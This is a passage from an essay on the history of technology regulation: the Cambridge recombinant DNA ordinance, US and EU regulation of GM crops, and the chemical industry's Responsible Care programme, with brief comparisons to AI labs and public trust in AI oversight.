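On 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an account by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned on the issue. Harvard and MIT agreed to the moratorium. The council later extended it, and it lasted until February 1977.

The council also wanted a review board. Some people suggested filling it with scientists, and others with a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. James Sullivan, the city manager, rejected both ideas (City of Cambridge, 1976). He thought a mixed board would split into camps, and he was wary of "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation". He appointed nine residents, including the health commissioner, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, a structural engineer,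 a nun, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University. None of the nine had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local newspaper.

The board worked like a jury. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It required the scientists to show that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". In its report, the board said that worry about the universities losing money or staff had never swayed its members, which a panel of biologists could hardly have said.

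The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed, and he then voted with everyone else. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) passed by nine votes to none. It differed from the federal guidelines mainly in these ways:

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
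|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH money | Anyone doing these experiments in the city |
| P4 experiments | Allowed in a P4 laboratory | Banned |
| Who checked | A biohazards committee in each institution | The same committee, with a community member whom the city approved, plus a city committee that could visit laboratories |
| Penalty | Loss of grants | $200 a day, and possible closure |

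Laboratories also had to monitor their workers' intestines for the bacteria and report any unusual illness. Under the provision most relevant to trust, if NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, Cambridge laboratories could not use that level until the city's committee approved it. The city used NIH's expertise without relying on NIH to maintain its standards. A later version, the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), keeps NIH's guidelines in force locally even if NIH abolishes them.

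The city's restrictions hindered some researchers. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the ordinance prohibited work that was "legal by NIH" standards. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or further away until their own laboratory was ready. Harvard researchers also said the moratorium had kept them from pursuing a discovery that a University of California team made in the spring of 1977. This was probably the insulin gene. If so, the team made the discovery partly by breaking the federal rules.

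### Why Congress passed nothing

In March 1977 people in Washington thought a federal law was inevitable, Cook-Deegan writes. The guidelines did not apply to private companies, an obvious gap. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 14 distinct bills between when the guidelines were issued and the end of 1978. One of the toughest, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. None of the 14 became law.

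Much of the argument was over whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Kennedy thought cities should be free to go further. Harvard wanted a federal override, largely because of its experience in Cambridge. It joined two other universities in a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Chira reports that a House subcommittee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. After congressional staff found procedural errors in the draft, the chairman accepted a colleague's version, which also contained a strong override. Harvard was therefore supporting binding law, level four on the scale of acceptance, to escape a local law it liked less.

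Many scientists had meanwhile decided that they had exaggerated the danger, and told Congress so. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had backed the original moratorium but now regretted it and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. The benefits of gene splicing were also easier to see by 1978, when scientists used it to make human insulin. Spivak and colleagues suggest that these benefits and a lack of demand for regulation may have outweighed legislators' ethical concerns.

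The scientists' self-regulation partly explains the lack of a federal law, but the lobbying and the reassuring evidence about safety probably mattered more. At first, self-regulation seems to have made a law more likely. According to Time magazine, the scientists at Asilomar had fanned public fear while believing that they had calmed it, and Spivak and colleagues think that the NIH guidelines probably caused the surge of interest in Congress. Once the bills stalled, the guidelines made it easier for Congress to drop them, because most academic work was already under some control. The threat of a law may also have kept researchers on their best behaviour.

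### What Asilomar left out

Krimsky, who later wrote a history of the controversy, was among the critics who thought that Asilomar had narrowed the agenda to laboratory safety. The molecular biologists at the conference had chosen the question they were best placed to answer. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how the American debate, which in the early 1970s was mainly about whether people should ever redesign human beings, turned after Asilomar to the risk of microbes escaping. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that the biologist Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there to raise the threat they posed.

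The reply is that a narrow question can at least be settled. The Cambridge board called the philosophical issues "beyond the scope of our charge" and reached a unanimous verdict within months, which it could not have done on the ethics of altering human beings. Some of the larger questions were also considered later. In 1980 leaders of the three main American religious denominations complained to President Carter that no agency was properly overseeing genetic engineering. A month later a doctor from the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients. NIH's committee later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy, using a list of more than a hundred questions.

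This defence is fair for medicine. It is weaker for commercial uses, which neither Asilomar nor the NIH guidelines dealt with, and which caused a much longer fight when genetically modified crops reached the market. Cambridge changed who made the decision, but the range of issues considered stayed about as narrow as at Asilomar.

### The companies arrive

Some companies sought approval that federal rules did not require. Several asked MIT's biohazards committee to review their plans before going to the public authorities, and the NIH committee later reviewed private projects under a policy of voluntary compliance. Others looked for places with less regulation. In California, Genentech settled in South San Francisco because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus put its laboratories in Emeryville, just outside Berkeley. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and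 hoped that nobody would enforce them.

Biogen, a firm based in Switzerland, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980, even though one of its founders, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, had earlier taken gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delays in the city. Neighbouring towns had not decided anything about the research, but Cambridge had decided "to allow the research if strict guidelines were followed", as the company's lawyer put it in The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980).

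By then the Cambridge committee had lost so many members that it could not function, and the council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. Scheffler found that Biogen's own letter of inquiry brought the repeal to light. Biogen then helped the city write new rules that covered manufacturing. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. The council passed the new ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci against. Biogen's president said that the ordinance held "no surprises".

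Genetics Institute, a firm with Harvard founders, tried to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on gene-splicing. About 200 residents came to a meeting about the proposal in 1981, and the town seemed ready to ban the research. The company then tried Boston, where it met another opposition campaign, and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's strict ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that anchored the industry. That probably overstates the ordinance's role a little. Biogen's internal documents show that its American scientists wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, which more or less meant Cambridge whatever the rules were. California's industry also grew quickly under looser rules. The ordinance made it safe to invest in a place where companies already wanted to be.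 Banks and landlords later asked the city's committee for proof that it had approved a firm, so the regulator's approval had become financially valuable, as we would expect if public trust affects company decisions through the market. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own, and the industry's trade association had been promoting Cambridge's as a model.

### Distrust, trust and obedience in Cambridge

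The citizens' board settled the dispute about university research but had a less consistent effect on public trust. In 1980 a former member of the board told a hearing on Biogen's plans that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of a factory. In the spring of 1982 no citizens came to oppose the company's expansion. That June a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Fears returned, and Biogen's president took samples from the sewers. Cambridge's pressing need for jobs and tax revenue also influenced opinion. Vellucci privately told the head of Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) reports that residents now feel protected by the process, unlike people in outlying towns. The department helps run that process,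 so it is not a neutral source.

Harvard and MIT reached the highest level of acceptance, obeying the ordinance when it was burdensome. Scientists had not written it, and Harvard tried to get Congress to override it, but both universities obeyed because the city could close their laboratories. Baltimore's letter suggests he did not think the city was entitled to decide. This is good evidence for the backlash hypothesis and against the idea that distrust weakens oversight, at least in a city. The same alarm did not produce a law in Congress, where the universities had more influence and opponents of regulation had time to wait.

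Biogen reached level four because it wanted rules that would not change. Capture explains part of this, since the company negotiated the 1981 ordinance to suit itself. But it accepted real inspections in return, so in Carpenter and Moss's terms this was weak capture at most. The legitimacy hypothesis also has some support, because the companies found that no rules were worse for business than rules the neighbours would accept. Cambridge could negotiate these terms because Harvard and MIT could not leave and the companies wanted to be near them. An AI lab can move more easily than a university, so a single city or state would have less power over it, though the lab might be just as reluctant to give up a large market.

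## Genetically modified crops in the United States and Europe

The companies that developed the first genetically modified (GM) crops could move their research far more easily than Harvard could, and they sold the same products in the United States and Europe. GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, often from another species, so that the plants survive weedkiller, for instance, or kill the insects that eat them. Monsanto, an American chemical company, led the field. When GM ingredients reached supermarkets in the 1990s, most Americans did not notice, but Europeans did, and the European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM products for years. Europe and America differed in much besides trust, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment, but the same firms dealt with regulators in both places, and one public trusted its regulators much more than the other did.

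### Monsanto asks for rules

In late 1986 four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush at the White House and asked for regulation, while the administration was trying to cut it back. The company had no genetically modified crops to sell yet. *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), a New York Times investigation that drew on company records and interviews, quotes one of the four recalling, "We told him that we have to be regulated." The executives feared that without federal rules consumers would be too wary to buy, which would ruin a very expensive investment in redesigning plants.

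The White House had already given the company much of what it wanted that June, in the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework covered the private companies that the NIH guidelines had left out, and divided oversight among three agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture oversaw GM plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversaw plants that make their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw foods and medicines. American policy came to follow the principle that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics, regardless of how it was made. Under this principle, a tomato that spoils slowly needs no extra scrutiny just because it was genetically engineered.

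*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, describes a dispute between the EPA, which wanted new procedures for assessing the risks of GM organisms, and the White House and the Department of Agriculture, which wanted to promote the industry. A White House working group wrote the regulatory framework in meetings closed to the public.

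Monsanto had also been pressing reluctant regulators. At an early meeting, William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, doubted that his agency should regulate field tests. People who attended said he gave way only when Monsanto executives raised the prospect of congressional hearings on pesticide-producing crops. The company obtained regulation under a framework that needed no new law, which kept genetic engineering away from Congress, "the forum where people sound their concern", as the journalist Bill Lambrecht wrote in an article quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1999).

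### The FDA's 1992 policy

At first Monsanto was patient with the public. A draft plan from October 1986 proposed inviting environmental and consumer groups to become regular advisers, and the company's president, Earle Harbison, expected that persuading the public would take at least a decade. In the early 1990s a new manager, Robert Shapiro, dropped this approach and used the company's influence in Washington to get its foods to market sooner.

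Vice President Dan Quayle announced the FDA's policy on genetically modified (GM) foods in May 1992. Companies could sell a GM food without government approval and decide whether to test it. The FDA also ruled out special labels, because a label might suggest there was something to worry about. Some of the agency's scientists objected. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, wrote that the policy rested on "the industry's pet idea" that inserting genes had no unintended effects worth the FDA's concern. The head of the agency's centre for veterinary medicine saw "ample scientific justification" for compulsory tests and review.

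The companies consulted the FDA anyway. When the agency proposed in January 2001 to require them to submit certain information, even supporters of the change expected it to make little difference in practice, because every company had been submitting the information voluntarily. The companies had therefore all reached level three on the scale of acceptance, carrying out a pledge, but this pledge was easy to keep because the industry had wanted the policy in this form.

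US regulation of GM crops is one of the better-documented candidates for capture. The industry's intentions are on record, and Henry Miller, who was responsible for biotechnology at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, said that the agencies had done "exactly what big agribusiness has asked them to do". But Carpenter and Moss also want proof that policy moved away from the public interest, which is harder to find. In 2000 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the GM foods then on sale, but recommended long-term studies. The public's clearest loss was choice, because the FDA did not require labels, although 81% of respondents in a January 1999 Time magazine poll wanted them to be mandatory.

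Most American shoppers had never had to decide whether they trusted the FDA on GM food, because they did not know that stores sold it. By late 1999, GM seeds produced about 60% of the food in grocery stores. But in August of that year, only 33% of Americans knew that supermarkets sold GM food, and fewer than 3% knew that soybeans were among the engineered crops. Wide sales of GM food are therefore weak evidence that the public trusted the FDA.

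In 2000, StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had not approved for people to eat, turned up in taco shells. Nobody documented any harm to health, but the recalls and trade disruption cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Issues in the Regulation of Genetically Engineered Plants and Animals*. Frito-Lay and Gerber said they would avoid certain GM ingredients. Even so, a few months later the FDA proposed asking companies to do little more than they were already doing.

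The 1992 policy may have hurt Monsanto more abroad. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who had spent over a decade trying to stop biotechnology experiments, called it the turning point. He told small groups in more than 30 countries that Americans were about to eat untested, unlabelled food. If the FDA had required tests and labels, he said, "it would have been more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition". Thomas Urban, a former head of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, thought that Monsanto should have insisted on labels. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because Rifkin has reason to exaggerate his own influence and Urban was judging a rival's strategy after it had failed.

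### Why Europeans were suspicious

Europeans had good reasons to distrust their regulators that were unrelated to genetic engineering. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* recounts that patients in several countries received transfusions of HIV-contaminated blood in the 1980s and 1990s, and that courts later convicted some of the officials involved. In 1996, the year American farmers began growing GM crops, the British government acknowledged a possible link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness.

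In a 1999 study in Science, George Gaskell of the London School of Economics and his colleagues compared public attitudes to biotechnology in Europe and the United States, using a 1996 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries and a 1997 American survey. Europeans were more anxious about GM food. Americans were much more supportive of it and had much more trust in their regulators, although they knew less of the textbook science. Americans were also less happy than Europeans with genetic testing and with transplanting animal organs into people, so they were not simply keener on new technology.

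According to The Irish Times' *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*, Gaskell thought food scares had probably alerted Europeans to the dangers of industrial farming and to weak oversight. He found less reason to blame the press, because the surveys came before the tabloid panic over "Frankenstein foods" and European newspapers had generally covered food biotechnology more positively than the Washington Post, though also more often.

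Mad cow disease cannot fully explain the difference, because Europe was already treating GM crops differently before the crisis. Its first law on releasing GM organisms, Directive 90/220, dates from 1990. In the late 1980s Monsanto met so much distrust in Europe, particularly among farmers, that Harbison began shifting the company's attention to Asia and Africa. The survey took place in the year of the crisis and has no earlier figure for comparison, so it doesn't show how far trust had fallen.

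Polls from the late 1990s show that British people distrusted the government more than the food they ate. *Government not trusted on food safety* (Farmers Weekly, 1999) reported a Cabinet Office survey in which 86% had confidence in the food they ate, yet most did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety. Another poll for ministers, which The Independent obtained, found that only 35% trusted the government to make decisions about biotechnology. People could be confident in familiar food without trusting ministers, but GM food was new, so they had no experience of their own to rely on.

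### The halt and the laws that followed

From 1998 the EU approved no new GM products. Governments stopped authorising them although no law required this, so people called the halt a de facto moratorium. In February 2001 the European Parliament voted for a rule change that should have helped to end the halt, but the moratorium was still in place in April 2003.

The EU rewrote its law on GM products between 2001 and 2003. Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 rules on releasing GM organisms into the environment and took effect in October 2002. A 2003 regulation covered GM food and animal feed. A company now needs a risk assessment and an authorisation before it can sell a GM product, and the product must carry a label. Businesses must also keep records so that officials can trace a GM ingredient through the supply chain. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU decided to create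 after mad cow disease, assesses the risks, and politicians and officials decide whether to approve the product.

Demand for labels was almost universal. In a Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's regular opinion surveys, 94.6% wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food, and 70.9% did not want it at all, according to Non-GMO Report's *Surveys show similar views among Americans and Europeans toward genetically modified foods*. Labels let shoppers avoid a product without having to trust the official who approved it, which gave a distrustful public an obvious reason to want them and companies a reason to fear them.

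The European case seems to fit only part of the backlash hypothesis. Europeans distrusted their regulators, a food scare alarmed them, and stricter law followed, as the hypothesis predicts. But it also predicts that companies end up under more oversight, and many companies were leaving Europe.

### How the companies responded

Developers have to notify the authorities before they plant a GM crop in an experimental field, so the number of notifications is a rough measure of GM crop research. In Europe, notifications fell 87% in four years, from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001 and about 33 in 2002. In the United States, there were between 900 and 1,100 a year. The figures come from *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, the campaign group GMWatch's copy of a Nature Biotechnology article about a study for the European Commission.

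The researchers also asked companies and public institutes what had happened to their projects. Two-thirds of the large companies had cancelled at least one. According to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*, small firms had stopped taking part in innovative plant research, and large ones had moved research, field trials and commercial sales outside the EU.

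*EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reported that the most common reason for cancelling a project was the unclear legal situation, which about 22% gave as their main reason. Low public acceptance and an uncertain market came next. Most of the fall in trials also happened before the 2001 directive took effect. This suggests that seed companies left Europe partly because its regulatory system could not reach decisions, rather than because it was strict. Biogen, by contrast, had chosen Cambridge because the city had reached a decision.

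The EU expected a surge of new field tests once the directive had settled the rules, according to *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Clear rules could remove regulatory uncertainty as a reason for companies to leave, but could do little about a lack of buyers. A seed company that obtains its authorisation still has to find farmers who will plant the crop and shops that will stock the food.

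Some products stayed on sale under the new rules, and by January 2004 companies could legally market food from 15 GM organisms in the EU, according to Times Higher Education's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004). Monsanto also kept close ties with American trade negotiators in the 1990s, while American officials publicly dismissed European consumers as ignorant of the science. Harbison, by then retired, thought this was hopeless: "You can't put a gun to their head." Exports of GM foods to Europe slowed to a stop. In 1999 Shapiro admitted to a Greenpeace conference that his company had been guilty of "condescension or indeed arrogance".

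European distrust eventually changed what Monsanto sold at home. In May 2004 the company dropped its plans for GM wheat after many American and Canadian farmers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it, according to the Financial Times' *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004). No regulator had required this, and the favorable rules Monsanto had obtained in Washington were of little use for a crop that overseas customers did not want.

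### Does trust cause acceptance, or follow from it?

Monsanto visited the White House in 1986 on the theory that people who trust the regulator will think GM food is safe and therefore accept it. The risk researchers Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon call this the causal chain account. In the alternative, the associationist view, people start with a good or bad general feeling about GM food, which influences their answers to every specific question, including whether they trust regulators.

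The two accounts can produce the same survey result. Suppose trust makes people see more benefits, seeing benefits makes them more accepting, and each link is a correlation of 0.7. Trust and acceptance will then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. They will also correlate at 0.49 if neither affects the other but both correlate at 0.7 with a general feeling about GM food.

Researchers can tell the accounts apart by comparing people who see equal benefits. If the causal chain is right and trust affects acceptance only through perceived benefits, trust and acceptance will be unrelated among these people. If the general feeling drives all three, and perceived benefit also correlates with it at 0.7, trust and acceptance will still correlate at about 0.33. That correlation will disappear only among people who have the same general feeling.

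Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in risk regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of British survey data. Their results favoured the associationist view, since people's general feeling about GM food accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance had in common. They concluded that trust in regulation expresses how acceptable people find GM food rather than determining it. If so, the Monsanto executives were wrong about what regulation could do for them, because a better regulator would not have made Europeans like GM food.

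The result is a serious reason for caution about surveys, but it does not settle the question. Correlations can fit one explanation better than another without proving it, and these data come from one country with an unusually bitter recent history of food scares. In *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, Kelley (2014) found some influence in both directions among 8,730 Australians he surveyed between 1994 and 2002. When he assumed that trust affects support for GM food and farming but support does not affect trust, the effect was 0.31 on a standardised scale. When he let support affect trust as well, trust's effect on support fell to 0.22, and support's effect on trust was 0.16.

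Kelley had to assume the strength of one link to estimate the others, which he admits is problematic. His trust questions also covered doctors and university scientists, not just the government's own committee. Even so, trust still has a sizeable effect after the correction. The largest effect, 0.44, came from whether people valued the things GM crops might achieve, such as cheaper food and richer farmers. This was twice the effect of trust. Monsanto's first products mainly helped farmers and offered shoppers no visible benefit, which may explain part of Europe's reaction regardless of what people thought of regulators.

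Siegrist's review *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021) concludes that most studies of trust are surveys that reveal little about cause, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people surveyed. Psychologists used to think that trust in authorities was linked to lower perceived risk only among people who felt they knew little about a hazard. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (2024) repeated the original study with 1,070 participants and 33 risks, and contradicted this well-known finding.

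Researchers can better isolate the effect of trust when something unrelated to a technology changes trust in its regulators. Mad cow disease comes close, since people learned nothing about genetic engineering from it. But by Gaskell's account it also turned people against industrial farming, so it may have changed how they felt about GM food in general, as well as their trust in regulators.

Surveys about AI have the same weakness. If people trust whoever oversees AI simply because they like AI, then low trust is a result of alarm about AI, and a government could not reduce that alarm by improving its regulator. The reversal among American Democrats and Republicans is better evidence, because it followed a change of president, which has no direct connection with what people think of AI.

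### Did the new food authority win back trust?

EFSA was a reasonable response to public demand for independent regulation. In a survey straight after Britain's 2003 national debate, GM Nation?, 79% agreed that organisations separate from government should regulate GM food, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. Outright opponents were a minority, at 36%, with 13% in support and 39% leaning neither way. These people might well have listened to a body they trusted.

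Trust rose slowly, and it isn't clear that EFSA was the cause. Between 2005 and 2010 Europeans' trust in national governments on biotechnology rose noticeably, but trust in the biotechnology industry rose more, according to *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*. In 2019, 60% trusted their national authorities on food risks and 58% trusted EU institutions, much the same as in 2010, Seed World reported. By 2025 the figures were 70% and 69%, with three or four points of the increase coming after 2022, according to EFSA's *More and more Europeans know how EU food safety works*. Most of the measured improvement therefore came after 2019, more than 15 years after the new laws. The food-risk questions cover everything from pesticides to food poisoning, so they are weak evidence of trust on GM crops in particular.

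Fear of GM food is hard to track over time. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports that 63% of EU citizens worried about GM ingredients in 2005, 66% in 2010 and only 27% in 2019. But GM ingredients barely moved in the ranking of worries, from sixth of 17 in 2010 to eighth of 15 in 2019, so the pollsters probably changed the question. A separate series of surveys, on the environment, shows a smaller decline in worry about GM farming, from 30% in 2002 to 19% in 2011, though the EU took in 12 new countries in between.

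Higher trust does not seem to have made approvals much easier. The large seed companies spent years seeking an exemption from the authorisation system, which they would have had little reason to do if approvals had become much easier. In 2026 they obtained an exemption for some of their plants.

### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

Plant breeders can now change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, or insert a gene from a plant that it could have crossed with naturally. The EU calls these methods new genomic techniques. Its new regulation on them entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from July 2028, according to the European Commission. The regulation's Category 1 covers plants with simpler changes that conventional breeding could also produce. Once officials verify that a plant belongs in this category, they will treat it like any conventional plant. Category 2 plants have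 more complex changes and still need authorisation, traceability and labels (ERA Portal Austria, 2026).

For category 1 plants, Europe now follows the principle that the United States adopted in the 1980s, which is to judge the plant and ignore the method used to produce it. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) calls this the "long-sought model" of Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva, three of the largest seed companies. The consumer group SAFE complained that negotiators had dropped safeguards that members of the European Parliament wanted, and that category 1 plants would need no labels or traceability. Campaigners also expect patents to strengthen the big companies. The law addresses this only mildly, by requiring developers of category 1 plants to disclose their patents in a public database.

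It is unclear how much trust contributed to this change. The law loosened the rules after trust in food authorities had risen, which fits the idea that distrust creates demand for regulation. But the Commission's stated reasons were scientific progress and competitiveness, and the companies had been lobbying for the change, so regulatory capture could explain it equally well. If the critics are right about labels, the companies have repeated the gamble of 1992. Nobody will know how shoppers react until at least 2028.

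### Obeying and leaving

In the United States, companies asked for oversight because they feared how consumers would react, then fully carried out a voluntary scheme, reaching level three. Their influence over the rules made it easy to comply. This is the best evidence so far for the capture hypothesis, at least on labelling. It also shows the limits of capture, because controlling the regulator's agenda did not persuade Europeans.

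In Europe, the companies that stayed reached level five on the scale of acceptance, obeying very costly rules that they disliked. The backlash hypothesis explains the tightening of the law fairly well, though Europe had special rules for GM organisms before the mad cow crisis. It explains the departure of other companies much less well. The scale has no level for a company that leaves, and a regulator with a strict law and 33 field trials oversees less than one with a looser law and 254. To that extent distrust weakened oversight, as the legitimacy hypothesis predicts, but the companies were reacting more to legal paralysis and lost customers than to doubt about the EU's right to regulate them.

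Leaving Europe would be more expensive for AI labs than for Monsanto in one respect. Monsanto could move a field trial to Iowa and lose only the site. A lab that does its research outside Europe still comes under European rules when it sells there, so it could escape them only by giving up its European customers.

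## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme after Bhopal

Chemical companies could not move their factories as easily as Monsanto moved its field trials, so when Americans turned against them in the 1980s, they had to live with the distrust or try to reduce it. The worst moment came in December 1984, when a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, and killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant.

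The chemical industry was unpopular even before Bhopal. In 1980, 30% of Americans had a favourable opinion of it and 40% an unfavourable one. By 1990 the figures were 14% and 58%, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. People thought the industry lacked self-control and did not put safety first. Only those who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones. The polls covered the industry, not the EPA, which regulated it.

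### Publishing the numbers

In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required factories with ten or more employees that handled large amounts of certain toxic chemicals to report how much they released, but it did not require them to release less. The EPA put the reports in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and published the first figures, for 1987, in June 1989.

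*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) cites research showing that the share prices of companies in the inventory fell on the day the figures came out, and that the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. People living near a factory could look up its emissions without having to trust the EPA's opinion of it, although they did have to trust the figures the company reported.

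Total releases fell by 38% to 51% after 1987, depending on the class of chemical. Nobody had collected the data before then, so we can't tell how much of the fall the inventory caused.

### What the companies promised

Canada's chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at how other dangerous industries had responded to disasters. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted its own version in October 1989, four months after the EPA published the first releases. A handful of sulphuric acid producers founded the association in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists avoiding costly government intervention among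 the association's reasons for the programme.

Trade associations seem to have rarely created programmes like this unless their industry was distrusted. They prefer lobbying for their members to policing them, and a company can get much of the benefit of that lobbying without joining. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and officials thought untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe.

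Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten guiding principles and six codes listing over 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbouring communities, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and what happened to products after sale. None of the codes set a target. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to the company. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

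The association had little power to enforce the codes. Companies graded themselves once a year, and the chief executive signed and submitted the form. The association's board, made up of executives from member companies, could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox wrote, about ten years later. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. A 1992 article in *Chemical Marketing Reporter* was headlined "Don't Trust Us, Track Us", but no outsider had to check the self-assessments.

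Some researchers expected persuasion to work, because the association held thousands of meetings a year where good companies could teach bad ones and executives might dread looking like laggards in front of their peers. Others expected polluters to join for the respectability and change nothing. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified a collective action problem in the programme, since all chemical companies share the industry's reputation and each would rather the others paid to improve it.

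### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the inventory to test these predictions, following 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each facility's expected emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and treated higher emissions as a sign of poor performance.

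The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than similar companies outside the programme. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, but few companies joined or left during those years, so the second test had little data on the effect of membership. Neither test produced any evidence that membership helped.

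The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the association, while members improved about as fast as they had before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies that had not signed up, in which case it had its largest effect on them.

One weakness of this study is that companies chose whether to join the programme. Those that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was, while those that were about to clean up anyway might have joined to get credit, which would make it look more effective.

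To get round this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, needed something that made a company more likely to join but did not affect pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used the company's other plants. If local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Dow would have less left to do to join the programme, but that pressure would do nothing directly to clean up its plant in Louisiana. They also used whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. The method fails if companies copy cleaner processes from one plant to another, which seems plausible, though the statistical checks did not detect a problem.

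The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of normal progress. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no significant effect on air pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version supports the idea that membership reduced pollution.

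Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at Responsible Care members' plants and by 2.6% a year elsewhere. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty companies tended to improve faster whether they had joined or not.

Accidents may be a fairer test of a programme that followed Bhopal. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found that Responsible Care did reduce serious accidents at work. The difference makes sense, because accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A company that prevents an explosion saves its own money, while most of the benefit of cutting toxic emissions goes to the neighbours.

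### Bringing in outside certifiers

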